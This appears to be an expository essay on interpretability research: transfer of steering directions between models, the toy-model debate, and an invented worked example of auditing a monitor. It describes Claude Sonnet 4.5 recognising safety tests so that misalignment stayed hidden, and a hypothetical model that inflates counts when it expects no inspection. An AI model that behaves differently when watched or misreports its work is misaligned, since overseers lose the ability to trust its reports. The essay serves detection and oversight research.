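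Such a theory is hard to test because developers release models for research or commercial reasons, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Most also come without intermediate checkpoints or copies trained from other random initializations.

### Tools that work across large models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, provide the broadest evidence that some findings transfer between language models. They studied all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the second model's activations from the first model's on the same prompt, then used it to convert tools from one model to the other.

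One tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Another was a direction that helps to pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well a converted tool works with

R = (E_converted − E_none) / (E_own − E_none)

where E is the effect with the converted tool, with no tool or with the model's own tool. If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, refuses 90% with its own direction and 45% with the converted one, R is 50%.

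| Prompts used to fit the formula | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC science questions | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same questions, plus prompts like those the tool is for | 102% | 88% | 98% |

A negative value means the converted tool did worse than no tool. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. With suitable prompts, model size mattered little, and a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked as well in a 70-billion-parameter one as the larger model's own direction did.

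This is strong evidence that large language models have corresponding representations of refusal, but it doesn't show whether findings from toy models transfer. All the models were trained on large amounts of text, and the method only works if both models respond meaningfully to the same prompts. It can't be used on a network that only adds numbers modulo 113, because that network has no activations for a harmful request. Armstrong and colleagues could apply the method to a two-layer language model, but the smallest model they used had a billion parameters.

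They also transferred only directions and did not test circuits or sparse autoencoder features. Models with corresponding directions may still use different algorithms.

The method is hardest to use when auditors are looking for an unknown aim, which is where safety researchers need it most. It works well only if the prompts cover the situations in which the tool operates, and these auditors do not know which situations those are. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a study in which Syed transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour between model families. The direction changed the second model's behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

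### The dispute over toy models

Toy language models have only a few layers but train on ordinary text. Their supporters say that studying them may reveal circuits that recur in larger models, as it did with induction heads, and may show which concepts and techniques help researchers reverse-engineer a network. Supporters accept that some techniques work less well in larger models, so they want researchers to test each lesson there.

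Critics object that toy tasks remove the hardest part of the problem, which is coming up with a good guess about how the network works. Researchers already know several ways to do modular addition, so they can guess what the network might be doing and check. Good guesses are much harder to find for the problems people use neural networks to solve, because nobody knows how to write an ordinary program for them. Critics also worry that researchers choose tasks that happen to give clear results, and that analysing circuits by hand takes too much work to scale.

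Defenders of toy-model research answer that simplified problems have often led to theories that work on real ones, and that nobody can predict which small mechanisms will matter. They also argue that analysis need not be fully automatic, as long as the human effort grows much more slowly than model size. Critics reply that toy research should at some point produce tools that engineers prefer to the alternatives.

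The dispute over how networks combine reorderings gives some support to both sides of the debate about toy models. Researchers who knew the mathematics still disagreed about the mechanism, but they could test each other's explanations thoroughly because the networks were small. A mistaken explanation of a frontier model would be much harder to detect. Toy models are therefore useful for testing interpretability methods even if their circuits do not recur elsewhere.

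Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to explaining models through neurons and circuits. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing molecules. They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what a terabyte-sized model has learned, including the rare cases where risks often arise. As an example, they cite months of work on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which researchers found components involved in one task, but these explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

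Friedman and colleagues' results support the point about rare cases, since their simplified networks failed on unusual inputs. But induction heads are a counterexample to the claim that no finding in this field has lasted. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons, such as directions for honesty. These patterns can be useful even when no circuit has been identified, but whether they transfer is also uncertain, because a direction that works on tested prompts may fail on others.

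Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working on safety problems in current models and measuring progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test now and which resemble the problem they ultimately want to solve. The team includes Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular addition circuit. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that he now considers the most ambitious vision for the field probably dead.

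The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the method was very simple, and that researchers could not have studied this behaviour a year earlier because models were not capable enough. Nor could they study it in a toy network that adds numbers, because such a network cannot recognize a safety test.

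The team does not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. One commenter on its post objected that scientists such as Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used, so a focus on near-term impact may discourage important work. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends studying problems that matter, not only toy problems, but also defends deep causal theories, which it says will probably lead to new techniques.

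Findings about current models still have to transfer to their successors. A method that stops Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing tests might fail on a successor that represents tests differently. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis can help by specifying when success on a proxy task should carry over.

### Checking an invented safety claim

The following example and its results are invented. Researchers train a small transformer to report how many crates a warehouse holds, and reward it for high numbers unless an inspector checks. The transformer learns to add 20 crates to the true count when the prompt says there will be no inspection. The researchers find a direction that is active when no inspection is coming, and a later layer that adds the 20. They find a similar direction in a frontier model that a company wants to use for its accounts. The company claims that monitoring this direction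 would reveal when the frontier model is about to misreport.

The small network saw the same 2,000 prompts thousands of times, so the direction might only mark prompts whose false answers the network had memorized. The researchers first test this by training ten new networks on fresh prompts at every step, and nine develop the direction. The finding does not depend on overfitting, though it may still depend on the simple task.

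Next they test whether the frontier model uses the same algorithm as the small network. They give both models a prompt about a warehouse with 60 crates, a sales target of 80 and no inspection, and both report 80. When they replace the representation of 60 with that of 90, the small network reports 110, as expected, but the frontier model still reports 80 because it was copying the sales target. Removing the direction makes both models report the true count. The direction therefore affects misreporting in the frontier model, but the company can no longer cite the toy circuit as the explanation and must base its claim on the interventions in the frontier model.

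Those interventions used only warehouse prompts, so the researchers also need new data. They use the direction to predict which of several hundred new prompts will lead to false reports, and record their predictions before looking at the answers. They are right for 95% of warehouse reports, 90% of invoices and 60% of software test results, where guessing would score 50%. They also check that the monitor does better than a search for phrases such as "no inspection". The company limits its claim to warehouse reports and invoices.

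Finally, another team prepares a blind test with 30 versions of the model. Ten were trained directly on examples of misreporting, ten learned to misreport from another model's answers, and ten are honest. The people running the monitor don't know which is which, and they set the alarm threshold in advance. The monitor flags nine of the models trained directly, three of those that learned from another model, and one honest model.

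These are the detection rates from the calculation about hidden aims, where a clean result reduced a 10% suspicion to 1.2% at the higher rate and only to 8% at the lower. Nobody knows which rate applies to misreporting that arises in ordinary training. The lower rate is the safer assumption, because models trained on another model's answers seem to carry fewer accidental traces of how researchers planted the behaviour. Even that rate is uncertain, since three detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. At a rate of 30%, an alarm would raise the suspicion from 10% to 25%. The company could therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, but it could not treat the absence of one as a reason to trust the model's accounts.
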